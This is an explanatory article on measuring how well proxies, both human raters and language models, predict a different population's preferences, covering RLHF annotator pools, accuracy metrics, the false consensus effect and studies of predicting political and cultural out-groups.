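# How accurately people and language models predict what a different population would prefer

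## What counts as an accurate prediction of another group's preferences?

People often have to act on the preferences of a group they cannot ask. A doctor asks a daughter what her unconscious parent would choose. A legislator votes on a bill with only a rough idea of what constituents think of it. In such cases a proxy, which may be a person, a crowd or a language model, judges what the target group (the population whose preferences the decision-maker wants to know) would prefer. Researchers in psychology, medicine, political science and computing have tested how accurate these judgements are, but they have not all defined accuracy the same way, and a proxy that does very well under one definition can be useless under another.

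Developers of AI systems routinely use proxies. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which does not by itself make it helpful or polite, so developers pay people (raters, annotators or labellers) to judge its outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs. Second, where more than one rater ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output. Fourth, the developer trains the language model further to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can also use such comparisons to test a new model, by showing raters an answer from the old model and one from the new and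 counting how often they prefer the new one. Records of these comparisons are called preference data.

Judging whether a prediction is accurate requires knowing whose preferences it is meant to match. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, is an unusually well-documented example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and had them rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Most of the contractors lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and three quarters were under 35. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI asked the contractors to infer what the person who wrote each prompt had intended. For borderline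 cases in the final evaluations, however, it asked them which output they would rather receive themselves. OpenAI had also chosen contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent.

The dataset therefore has three possible target groups (users, contractors and researchers). Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors were clearly not representative of everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. Two contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time, but most comparisons had only one rater, so the data don't show where a second would have disagreed.

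According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), preference labels still come from paid annotators inside managed production systems, often crowdworkers or contractors. Some developers now have a language model do the ranking, which puts the labels one step further from any target group. Public preference datasets seldom include detailed rater demographics (*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, 2026), so outsiders can rarely check which raters stood in for which group.

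### Own view or prediction

A rater may be giving their own view or predicting a group's view. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) study both in *From Fallback to Frontline*, using toxic online comments. A rater who is asked "Do you find this comment toxic?" gives their own view. If the rater belongs to the target group, the answer is a direct judgement. If the rater does not, and somebody uses the answer as the group's anyway, it is a proxy judgement, even though the rater predicted nothing. A rater who is asked "What percentage of women would find this comment toxic?" makes a prediction.

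A man who honestly reports that he finds a comment harmless has made no mistake, though someone who treats his answer as women's opinion may have. If he predicts that 20 per cent of women will object and 60 per cent do, his prediction is wrong. Many instructions don't specify whether raters should report their own view or predict another group's. Coyne argues that when raters are asked only to judge whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some report their own standards, some guess at company policy and some guess at the community's views.

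### Five things one might predict

In an invented example, an AI assistant has drafted four replies to a customer's complaint. In group A, 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of people approve of replies one to four. In group B, the figures are 70, 70, 30 and 30. The developer cares about B's preferences, but the only available proxy reflects A's.

The developer might want to predict whether a particular member of B will approve of reply one. Someone who knows only the group figures should always guess the majority answer, which will be right 70 per cent of the time, and would need information about that person to do better.

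More often the goal is to predict the group mean, here the share of B who approve. Amin and colleagues write it as f*(x, g) = E[Y(x)], the average answer Y to item x over people drawn at random from group g. The mean determines the whole distribution of answers to a yes-or-no question, but not to a question on a five-point scale, where an average of 3 could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the group loves the reply and half hates it.

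A developer who is just picking a reply needs only the ranking of the options, which is even less information than the mean. In B, replies one and two tie for first. But a developer deciding whether B needs a different assistant from A needs the difference between the groups on each item, f*(x, B) − f*(x, A). In this example, the differences are −10, +10, −10 and +10 points.

### The measures, applied to the example

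Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between prediction and truth, or (1/n) Σ |prediction − truth| over n items. Suppose a proxy reports group A's figures as group B's and is off by 10 points on every reply. Its mean absolute error is then 10 points, which most people would call decent.

Mean squared error squares each gap before averaging, so one big miss costs more than several small ones. It also splits into two parts. Put the same question about one item to many proxies, or many times to one model. Bias is the average of their errors, variance is the scatter of their estimates around their own average, and

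mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The proxy who copies A has a bias of 10 points on each reply and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100. Asking one random member of B and treating the answer as the group's, with 100 for approval and 0 for disapproval, has no bias but a variance of 70 × 30 = 2,100. The developer would have to average the answers of 21 members of B to match the proxy's error, assuming that the members' errors are independent. Errors that raters share do not average away. The proxy's bias has to be squared item by item, because its errors run +10, −10, +10, −10 and averaging them first would make it look unbiased.

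Correlation, r, measures whether predictions and true values rise and fall together. It is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Adding 15 points to every prediction does not change r. A's figures correlate with B's at 0.89.

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two judgements match. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement expected by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). On the majority verdict, approve or reject, A and B agree on all four replies, so agreement is 100 per cent and kappa is 1. A random member of A and a random member of B agree 62, 54, 54 and 62 per cent of the time on the four replies, an average of 58. Two random members of B agree 58 per cent of the time on each reply. Both pairings have a kappa of 0.16, so a developer who checked outsiders' labels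 against insiders' labels this way would find that using the wrong group made no difference. Coyne also objects to using kappa here because people who report a population's varied preferences have no reason to agree, whereas agreement between raters is a sensible check when there is one right answer.

Difference accuracy, unlike these measures, tests predictions of the differences between groups. Amin and colleagues calculate it by subtracting one predicted group mean from the other on each item, correlating the results with the true differences, and counting how often the sign is right. The copier gives both groups the same figures, so it predicts a difference of zero all four times and gets no sign right.

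Now bring in a rival proxy who puts both groups 15 points too high on every reply.

| Measure | Proxy who copies A | Proxy 15 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error for B | 10 points | 15 points |
| Mean squared error for B | 100 | 225 |
| Correlation with B's figures | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Majority verdicts right for B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Signs of the A–B difference right | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

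The copier is the better proxy by either error measure, the rival is better by correlation or difference accuracy, and the two tie on majority verdicts. The copier is the better choice for a developer who needs B's approval rates, but a developer who wants to know whether A and B want different things would learn nothing from it, despite its score of 0.89.

Predictions about individuals have the same problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of language models that imitate individual survey respondents, scores accuracy as 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range of the scale) and reports the correlation across people separately. The correlation is necessary because a model can score well on accuracy without telling people apart. If everyone answers 3 or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 3.5 for everybody scores 87.5 per cent.

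### When the spread matters

There are several ways to measure the distance between two whole answer distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in one group answers 3, while half of the other group answers 1 and half answers 5, the distance is 2, even though the means are identical. The Jensen–Shannon divergence suits options with no order, such as brands. It measures how far each distribution is from the midpoint of the two and averages the results.

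*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can change a verdict. It tested ten language models on an unpublished 2010 survey about buying Korean instant noodles under 12 promotions. Several models came reasonably close to the human averages for the number of packets bought. But the best model was 1.47 packets from the true distributions by Wasserstein distance, while a crude baseline that used the same pooled human distribution for every promotion was 0.64 away. The baseline was built from the human data, so it is more a reference point than a rival predictor. For brand choice, a predictor that put all its weight on the winning brand named the winner every time, but it was further from the real distribution than the pooled baseline (0.216 against 0.074 by Jensen–Shannon).

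How accurate a prediction appears also depends on the distance measure. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models looked close to human security experts on Jensen–Shannon scores. A chi-square score, which gives more weight to mismatches on answers the experts rarely gave, ranked the models quite differently and showed large mismatches for most.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that a synthetic population can match the distribution of human answers on every question while consisting of respondents whose combinations of answers no human gave. This hardly matters for estimating a single approval rate, but it matters a lot for learning which people hold two views together.

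### The noise ceiling

A predictor's accuracy should be judged against the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, given how inconsistently people answer the same question twice. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people, respondents who repeated 17 tasks matched their own earlier answers with 81.72 per cent accuracy on average. An accuracy of 75 per cent on those tasks would therefore be a good result for a model.

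The retest figure is only a rough ceiling on a predictor's accuracy, and is probably too low. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time will match their own earlier answer only 82 per cent of the time, but a predictor who knows the usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time. People also change their minds between surveys, which lowers the retest figure further. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses retests ten days apart in one survey and two years apart in another, and treats the human retest figure as a lower bound on people's reliability because their views may change in between.

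Group means are noisy largely because too few people were asked. Reliability is usually estimated by splitting the respondents in two, correlating the halves' means across items, and scaling the result up to the full sample with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). In classical test theory, the ceiling on correlation is the square root of the reliability, a rule that *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies to ratings of images. If the halves correlate at 0.68, the reliability is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90.

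This assumes that raters' inconsistency is random, and it may not be. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that it was skewed in particular directions in two preference datasets. Dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts, which limits how precisely a proxy can be scored against that verdict.

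### The same pattern in real data

The four replies have a close counterpart in a survey of 90 societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models from 2025 and early 2026 to estimate how acceptable people in each society find 150 everyday scenarios, such as laughing or arguing in a given place. The models predicted which scenarios people in a society find more acceptable much better than they predicted which societies find a given scenario more acceptable. Their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 across scenarios within a society, but at only 0.23 to 0.33 across societies within a scenario. The estimated differences between societies were also less than half their true size.

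Noise does not explain the low correlations. The noise ceiling for the comparison across societies was 0.90, and correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The survey relied on convenience samples, mostly students, which might have made the models look less accurate. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about students specifically, its correlation with the students' answers rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

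## Are people's own preferences a good guide to other people's?

People predicting what others prefer can always use their own preference as evidence. Psychologists call this social projection. Nearly everyone does it, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s over whether it is a mistake.

### The sandwich-board study

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reports the best-known experiment. Eighty Stanford undergraduates came for a study of "communication techniques", and the experimenter asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board and tally people's comments. Half the boards read "Eat at Joe's" and half read "Repent". Students who refused still got course credit. Each student ticked a box in private to accept or refuse, then estimated what percentage of their peers would accept.

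Forty-eight students agreed to wear the board and 32 refused. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62.2 per cent of students would wear it, and those who refused estimated 33.0 per cent, so each group thought it was in the majority. When 104 other students only imagined being asked, the average estimates were almost the same, at 61.4 and 30.4 per cent.

The same pattern also appeared when Ross and colleagues asked 80 students to place themselves in one of two categories on 34 items, such as shy or not shy, and estimate how many college students belonged in each. On 32 of them, students thought a category was more common if they were in it. Students who preferred brown bread to white estimated that 52.5 per cent of college students preferred brown, while those who preferred white estimated that 37.4 per cent did. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, summarises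 a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall.

The false consensus effect is the gap between how common a choice seems to people who make it and how common it seems to people who don't. Zubrod and colleagues instead define it as overestimating how many people share one's views, but the effect can occur without overestimation. In the sandwich-board study, 70 per cent of students agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" board. Those who agreed underestimated their own support, guessing that 60.8 per cent would agree. The effect was still present because those who refused guessed 43.3 per cent.

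Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mix with others who resemble them, and they find their own choice easier to imagine than the alternative. They also fill in the vague details of a situation in their own way, so a student who pictures jeering classmates and one who pictures a pleasant stroll are in effect predicting responses to different requests. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, a 1990 article in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, supports this last explanation. It found larger gaps on items that left more room for interpretation.

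Ross and colleagues considered the estimates egocentrically biased, whatever the cause. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) divides the argument that the effect is an error into two claims. The first is that a person's own answer is a sample of one, so anyone who knows anything else about the population should ignore it. The second is that when two groups give different estimates of the same percentage, at least one group must be wrong. The second claim is true, but it doesn't show that either group reasoned badly.

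### Dawes's reply: one answer is still a sample

The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that a sample of one is small but not worthless. Krueger and Clement illustrate the calculation with an urn of 100 chips, each blue or red, in which every mix from no blue chips to 100 is equally likely. Each of the 101 mixes has a probability of 0.0099, and the best guess at the share of blue is 50 per cent. If one chip is drawn and it is blue, the all-red mix is ruled out and mixes with more than 50 blue chips become more likely. The probability of 80 blue chips, for example, rises to 0.0099 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.0158. Averaging over all the mixes with their new probabilities gives an expected share of 67 per cent blue.

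For a large population, the calculation reduces to

estimated share = (k + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is the number of draws and k is the number of blue chips among them. A person's own answer counts as one draw. Someone who holds a view has k = 1 and n = 1, and should estimate that 2/3 of people hold it. Someone who doesn't hold it has k = 0, and should estimate 1/3. Two people who reason perfectly but know only their own minds should therefore disagree by 33 points. The students in the sandwich-board study disagreed by 29.

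Dawes (1999) later framed the argument in terms of correlation. What most people do helps predict what one person will do only because the two are correlated. A correlation works in both directions, so one person's behaviour also helps predict what most people do. Psychologists call this inference "false consensus" only when people make it from their own behaviour.

If every true percentage is equally likely, following the rule cuts the expected mean squared error by a third compared with always guessing 50 per cent (from 833 to 556, in squared percentage points). But the rule beats a guess of 50 only when the majority is larger than about 70 per cent. On the sandwich board question, where 60 per cent accepted, the students would have done better to ignore their own choices and guess 50.

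Dawes's rule also explains, without assuming vanity, why people with unusual views overestimate agreement so much. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes false consensus as much more pronounced among people in the minority. Someone in a 30 per cent minority who follows the rule will estimate that 67 per cent of people agree with them, and someone in the 70 per cent majority will make the same estimate and be nearly right.

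But this assumes that the predictor knows nothing else. Suppose someone who holds a view and someone who doesn't both learn how the same 20 randomly chosen people answered, and k of the 20 hold the view. The holder should then estimate (k + 2) / 23 and the non-holder (k + 1) / 23. The justified gap shrinks to 1/23, or about 4 points, whatever the 20 said. (Krueger and Clement give 4.55 points, because they count the predictor's own answer among the 20.) Most adults know far more than 20 people, which makes a gap of 29 points look suspicious. But acquaintances are not a random sample, and few of them will have said what they think about wearing a sandwich board.

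### Hoch: many people should project more

In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) tested whether projecting their own attitudes onto others made people's predictions more or less accurate. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. Hoch then modelled how much weight each participant should have given their own attitudes relative to whatever else they knew or believed about the target.

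Overall, 65 per cent of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Only 16 per cent of those predicting fellow students' attitudes relied too much on their own, as did 24 per cent of those predicting a spouse's. The typical husband or wife would therefore have predicted better by assuming more agreement. But among those predicting the average consumer's attitudes, 63 per cent relied too much on their own.

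Some participants would have predicted more accurately if they had projected their own attitudes more, even though they already overestimated how much others agreed with them. Hoch found that participants had trouble picking out useful information about the target and applying it consistently. People can therefore predict better by relying consistently on a slightly misleading cue, such as their own attitude, than by using a better cue badly.

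### Separating justified projection from overuse

People who have a preference may think it is more common than people who don't, but that gap can't show whether people project too much, because some gap is justified. Krueger and Clement avoided this problem by asking each person about many items and looking at the pattern of that person's errors.

In their example, 70 per cent of filmgoers like actor A, 70 per cent like B, 30 per cent like C and 30 per cent like D. One filmgoer likes A, B and C but not D. She can't tell which of her tastes puts her in the minority, so her best guess is that the actors she likes are the popular ones. If she guesses 80, 80, 80 and 20 per cent, her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10. These correlate with her own likes at 0.66, so she tends to overestimate the actors she likes and has projected too much. If she guesses 60, 60, 60 and 40 per cent, her errors are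 −10, −10, +30 and +10. The correlation is then −0.17, so she has projected slightly too little. Both sets of guesses correlate with the actual percentages at 0.58.

The test is based on the idea that someone who has used a piece of evidence properly can't improve her estimates by using it differently. If her errors correlate with her own tastes, she could improve her estimates by changing the weight she gives those tastes. Krueger and Clement call a positive correlation between a person's answers and errors a "truly false consensus effect".

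**Warnings and feedback.** In their first experiment, Krueger and Clement asked 122 Brown University undergraduates whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry". The students later estimated what percentage of people would agree with each one. The true percentages came from the inventory's national sample. Krueger and Clement warned some students that people who agree with a statement usually overestimate agreement and people who disagree underestimate it, and asked them to bear this in mind. Other students saw the true percentage after each estimate. A third group got both the warning and the feedback, and a fourth got neither.

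On all 40 statements, students who agreed with the statement gave a higher average estimate of agreement than students who disagreed. Each student's estimates correlated with their own answers at 0.35 on average, while the true percentages correlated with those answers at only 0.18. The students' own answers were therefore informative, but less so than the students assumed. Their answers correlated with the errors in their estimates at 0.16, a measure of how much they overused their own answers.

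Neither the warning, the feedback, nor the two together significantly reduced projection or its overuse. The average gap between the estimates of students who agreed with a statement and those who disagreed was 12.7 points without help and 9.1 with both kinds, a difference that could easily be chance. Feedback did lower the average error, from about 22 points to between 18 and 19, by making the estimates less extreme. The students learned that most percentages were nearer the middle than they had thought, but they did not learn to give their own answers less weight.

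The students would have been less accurate if they had stopped projecting altogether. Their estimates correlated with the truth at only 0.07, and this fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement held the students' own answers constant. The little they knew about which statements were more popular came from projecting. They also didn't know how typical they were. A student whose answers match the population's should project more than one whose answers don't, but the correlation between typicality and projection was 0.003.

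In the second experiment, 97 students responded to a single statement, "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Those who agreed with it estimated that 65.5 per cent of people would agree, and those who disagreed estimated 45.4 per cent. Each student then saw the answer of another participant, supposedly drawn at random from a database, and guessed what that person would estimate. The students expected other people to project their own answers onto the population, and by about the right amount. They thought that someone who agreed would estimate 66.0 per cent and someone who disagreed 48.5 per cent.

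The students saw this bias in others but barely corrected for it in themselves. A student's own answer shifted their final estimate by 21.2 points, while the other person's answer shifted it by 9.5. The bias was clearest among students who saw an answer opposite to their own. They all had one "agree" and one "disagree" to go on, so by Dawes's rule they should have estimated 50 per cent. Those who agreed estimated 58.9 per cent, and those who disagreed estimated 47.2 per cent.

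**Twenty other people's answers.** For the third experiment, Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students at Brown and the University of Rhode Island and asked how many Stanford students had accepted. They then told the students to suppose that they had met one participant who had accepted, then three, then 20, with no refusals at any stage. Here is how far apart the two camps should have been by Dawes's rule, and how far apart they were:

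| Other students known to have accepted | Justified gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 17 points | 17 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 15 points |

Krueger and Clement stress that the gap hardly closed, and by the last row it is more than three times what the rule allows. When the students had no other information, though, they projected less than the rule allows. They seem to have given their own answer about the same weight whatever else they knew, and that weight happened to be about right in the middle row.

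The students made a larger error in the last row. After hearing of 20 acceptances out of 20, those who would have worn the board estimated that 66.7 per cent had accepted, and those who would have refused estimated 51.8 per cent. The rule gives 96 and 91. Both groups' estimates were off far more because they underused other people's answers than because they overused their own. Their caution might have been reasonable, since the 20 answers were hypothetical and a student could have good grounds for thinking that few people would wear such a thing. But 97 other students were also too cautious in a version with chips in an urn, where the instructions said that every mix was equally likely. After one blue chip, three quarters of them still guessed 50 per cent. After 20 blue chips out of 20, the average guess was 83.6 per cent, when it should have been 95.5.

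### When the answer comes from a different population

In his argument, Dawes treats the predictor as a random member of the target group. That was not quite true even in these experiments, where Brown students estimated the answers of American adults in general. Sixty-one per cent of the students said that criticism hurt them terribly, compared with 47 per cent of the national sample.

People's own preferences can also help them predict a different group's, if the two groups tend to have similar preferences. In a simple model, suppose the two groups have the same percentage on a fraction c of questions and unrelated percentages on the rest. Someone who holds a view should then estimate its share of the other group at 1/2 + c/6, and someone who doesn't should estimate 1/2 − c/6. The justified gap between their estimates is c/3, which is 33 points when the groups always match, 17 when they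 match half the time, and zero when they are unrelated. If the other group tends to want the opposite, people who hold a view should give a lower estimate than people who don't.

People project less onto groups they don't belong to. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005) is a meta-analysis of the existing research. Its main figures, as reported in *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'* (Riketta and Sacramento, 2008), come from 48 studies. People's descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.46 on average with their descriptions of an in-group, and at 0.13 with their descriptions of an out-group. In-group projection was even stronger for groups that experimenters had made up in the laboratory, which nobody could have known anything about.

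These correlations compare what people believe about themselves with what they believe about a group. They don't show whether either figure is too high, because that depends on how alike the groups really are. Krueger and Zeiger addressed this more directly in 1993, using the same kind of personality statements and the same test for overuse. According to Krueger and Clement, people projected too much when estimating answers for the general population and for their own sex, but not for the other sex.

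The test can't show that people judge out-groups more accurately, because it detects only errors that correlate with the predictor's own answers. A man could misjudge the share of women who agree with most statements by 30 points and still pass, as long as his errors were unrelated to whether he agreed with the statements himself.

How much people project seems to depend on more than how informative projection would be. In two experiments, Riketta and Sacramento described an out-group as either cooperating or competing with the participants' own group, and participants rated a cooperating group as more like themselves than a competing one. Perceived similarity between the two groups didn't explain the result in the experiment that measured it. Yet competition is poor evidence that another group has different preferences because, as Riketta and Sacramento point out, groups often compete when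 they want the same thing.

Whether people should project less depends on what they would do instead. In the example of the four draft replies to a customer's complaint, 70 per cent of group B approve of each of the first two replies and 30 per cent approve of each of the other two. A member of group A likes the first two and dislikes the others. If she applies Dawes's rule to B as though she belonged to it, she will estimate 67, 67, 33 and 33, and be about 3 points out on each. If she decides that her own taste is no guide to B's, and has no other information, she will guess 50 every time and be 20 points out. If she believes that B generally wants the opposite of what A wants, she might guess 33, 33, 67 and 67, and be 37 points out. She becomes less accurate the further she moves from projection, though the order would be reversed if B really did want the opposite.

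A predictor who projects her own opinion onto one group but not the other will also predict a difference between them, even if she knows nothing else about either group. If she estimates 67 per cent approval in her own group and 50 per cent in the other, she has predicted a difference of 17 points from her own opinion alone. A predictor who projects equally onto both groups makes the opposite mistake and predicts no difference.

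Krueger (2002) calls it well established that projection makes people's judgements of others more accurate. The exceptions Krueger discusses are "empathy gaps", where projecting misleads people. In pilot studies, Herzog, Hattula and Dahl (2021) found that marketers' most common way of trying to avoid false consensus is to suppress their own preferences when they predict what consumers want. Hoch's results suggest that suppression goes too far. Most of the people who predicted the average consumer did project too much, but they needed to give their own attitudes less weight rather than none.

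## How much accuracy is lost when the target is a different group?

People usually predict the preferences of out-groups less accurately than those of their own group. This is expected, since their own preferences are weaker evidence about a group they don't belong to. The loss of accuracy varies a great deal, and in some comparisons outsiders do about as well as insiders. When people compare two groups, they often know which one cares more about something but overestimate the difference.

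### How often people are wrong about others

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers, mostly from economics, in which researchers asked people what others think, do or are like. The papers cover 434 separate beliefs, such as Saudi men's estimates of how many other Saudi men support women working outside the home. Bursztyn and Yang counted a belief as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. This margin keeps small errors from counting as wrong and allows comparisons between beliefs measured in different units, such as percentages and incomes. However, the margin is very wide where the true values vary widely, and on some questions about income nearly everyone is counted as correct.

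Even so, most respondents were right on only 20 per cent of the beliefs. On more than 30 per cent, over three quarters of respondents were wrong.

The errors also tended to run in one direction, so averaging many people's estimates won't remove them. On about 80 per cent of the beliefs, at least 60 per cent of respondents were on the same side of the truth. In Europe, three people overestimate the share of immigrants in the population for every one who underestimates it, and in the United States the ratio is more than 11 to one.

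Bursztyn and Yang could compare in-groups with out-groups in only eight papers, five of them about Democrats and Republicans. They give no pooled percentage for in-groups or out-groups. On more than half of the questions, more people were right about their own group than about the other one, and estimates for out-groups were more scattered and more one-sided. For instance, Democrats were 42 per cent more likely than Republicans to estimate correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. This kind of comparison is useful for choosing a proxy because Democrats and Republicans were predicting the same group. When the same people predict two groups, they may do worse on one because it is harder to predict.

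Seventeen papers also recorded respondents' own views or behaviour, which mostly correlated positively with their beliefs about others. For out-groups the correlation was negative, so people tended to see the out-group as their opposite. Robbins and Krueger's earlier meta-analysis found a weak positive correlation for out-groups. Politics may explain the difference, since most of the out-groups in the newer papers are rival parties, which actually disagree about many things.

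The 20 per cent figure probably understates people's accuracy. Bursztyn and Yang did not select papers for finding misperceptions, but they acknowledge that researchers may be more likely to publish on subjects people get wrong. They also treat a group's own answers as the truth. On a stigmatised subject, outsiders' guesses could be closer to what the group really thinks than those answers are.

In every paper but one, respondents' beliefs moved in the intended direction after researchers gave them the true figures or tried to change their minds in some other way. Beliefs moved at least halfway to the truth in about 40 per cent of the studies, and did not overshoot it in any. A lack of information therefore seems to explain part of the error. But someone who has just been told the answer to a question no longer has to predict it, and may do no better on the next one.

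### Predicting people who disagree with you

In 2024 the psychologists Bryony Payne, Geoffrey Bird and Caroline Catmur published two studies, each with 128 Americans, in which participants predicted the views of real individuals. According to King's College London's *People are consistently and confidently wrong about those with opposing views* (2024), participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with a statement, such as that immigrants are good for society. They then saw how another person had rated it, predicted that person's answer to a second statement, for example one about access to abortion, and said how confident they were.

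The other person counted as in-group or out-group based only on the first statement: in-group if the two answers were at most one point apart, and out-group otherwise. Two people from the same party could therefore be out-group to each other on one statement and in-group on the next. The researchers dropped trials on which the participant gave the neutral answer.

*We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (Nautilus, 2024) reports that participants predicted a person's answers exactly just over half the time for in-group members and 39 per cent of the time for out-group members. Random guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. Participants' average confidence was almost the same for both groups, at 74 and 72 per cent. They could give up part of their possible winnings to see up to five more of the person's answers. They asked for at least as many about out-group members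 as about in-group members and were still less accurate about them, so laziness doesn't explain the gap.

In *People think they are much better at understanding others than they actually are*, Payne and Catmur (2024) report that more confident predictions about out-group members were more likely to be wrong. A later study did not repeat this result. In *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025) had 142 Americans make 56 predictions each. Confidence rose with accuracy for both groups, but the correlation was only about half as strong for out-group members (0.16 against 0.31). Accuracy was 44 per cent for in-group members and 38 per cent for out-group members, a smaller gap than in the earlier study. People's confidence is probably a weak guide to whether they are right about an out-group.

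The researchers' choice of people to be predicted may have widened the gap. In both years, they picked people who had given the most common answers in an earlier survey of 703 Americans, so a participant who disagreed with one of them on the first statement was rejecting the most common view. The two statements in each pair were correlated, so the participant's own opinion was probably a poor guide to the second answer too. Some of the lower accuracy for out-groups could therefore be due to participants' own unusual opinions. A participant who knew the most common answer to every statement would have scored 100 per cent for both groups.

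### What people think their rivals think

*Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) tested how accurately people predict their political opponents' reactions. Participants read about an action by one US party that would disadvantage the other, such as making a sitting governor from the other party disclose their taxes. Some rated how much they disliked such an action by the other party. Others predicted how much a member of the other party would dislike it if the participant's own party did it. The predictions were much more negative than the real reactions. They were about as negative when the scenario mentioned only "Party A" and "Party B", so dislike of a particular party can't be the whole explanation.

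The error seems to depend on competition. When Lees and Cikara rewrote the scenarios so that one party's action helped the other, they found no significant error. Democrats reacted slightly more warmly than Republicans to these actions, and the parties' predictions of each other showed the same difference.

They also tested scenarios that set men against women, such as integrating a single-sex school choir. Women overestimated how negatively men would react, while men's predictions about women were not significantly off. Both groups made about equally negative predictions, but women actually objected more than men did, so men's predictions were closer to the truth. A proxy can therefore be accurate without any special knowledge of the target group.

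Another experiment, with a national sample of 536 people, gives a rough idea of how much of the error is specific to out-groups. Participants who predicted how a fellow member of their own party would react to the other party's action also overestimated the negativity, but by less. On the scale of Lees and Cikara's statistical model, predictions of dislike were too high by 0.34 for fellow members and by 0.75 for rivals, so nearly half of the error was present even when the target belonged to the participant's own party. On the other two measures, opposition and political unacceptability, the proportion was a little over a third.

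Ruggeri, Većkalov and colleagues, in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of Lees and Cikara's experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a local group division in each country. The original results broadly held. Participants were too pessimistic about the other side's views, and attributed less hostile motives to it once they learned they had been.

All these people were predicting the answers of rivals in their own country. There is much less evidence on how well people predict the answers of people in another country. Of the eight papers in which Bursztyn and Yang compared in-groups with out-groups, only one, on climate change, involved groups from different countries. Its researchers varied the nationality of the population whose beliefs participants had to estimate, and they also found significant biases.

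### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) measured both the direction and the size of the differences people perceive between the two groups. A count of wrong answers would not show whether someone had exaggerated a difference or had it backwards. The study used a questionnaire on five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Each concern has two scores, one for how relevant people find it and one for how far they agree with statements about it. The 2,212 participants, all American visitors to a research website, filled in some parts as themselves and others as a "typical liberal" or a "typical conservative" would.

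On average, participants correctly predicted that liberals care more about harm and fairness, and that conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity. But they predicted an average gap of 1.41 points on a six-point scale, while the real gap averaged 0.57. Some participants may have taken "typical" to mean a party-line believer rather than an average member, but they would still have been exaggerating, because even people who called themselves extremely liberal and extremely conservative differed by only 0.98 points.

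The same data show how much group membership helps. The table gives the average error size across the ten scores, in standard deviations, calculated from the errors Graham and colleagues list for their own sample.

| Who made the prediction | Error about conservatives | Error about liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Moderates | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Conservatives | 0.41 | 0.30 |

In a study by Graham and colleagues, liberals' errors about conservatives were twice as large as conservatives' errors about their own group. But conservatives were almost as accurate about liberals as liberals were, and moderates were slightly more accurate about liberals than either group. Liberals did worse on their own side when the predictions were also compared with a national survey, and Graham and colleagues conclude that liberals were the least accurate about both groups. They caution that the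 conservatives who visited the study's website may have known more liberals than most conservatives do.

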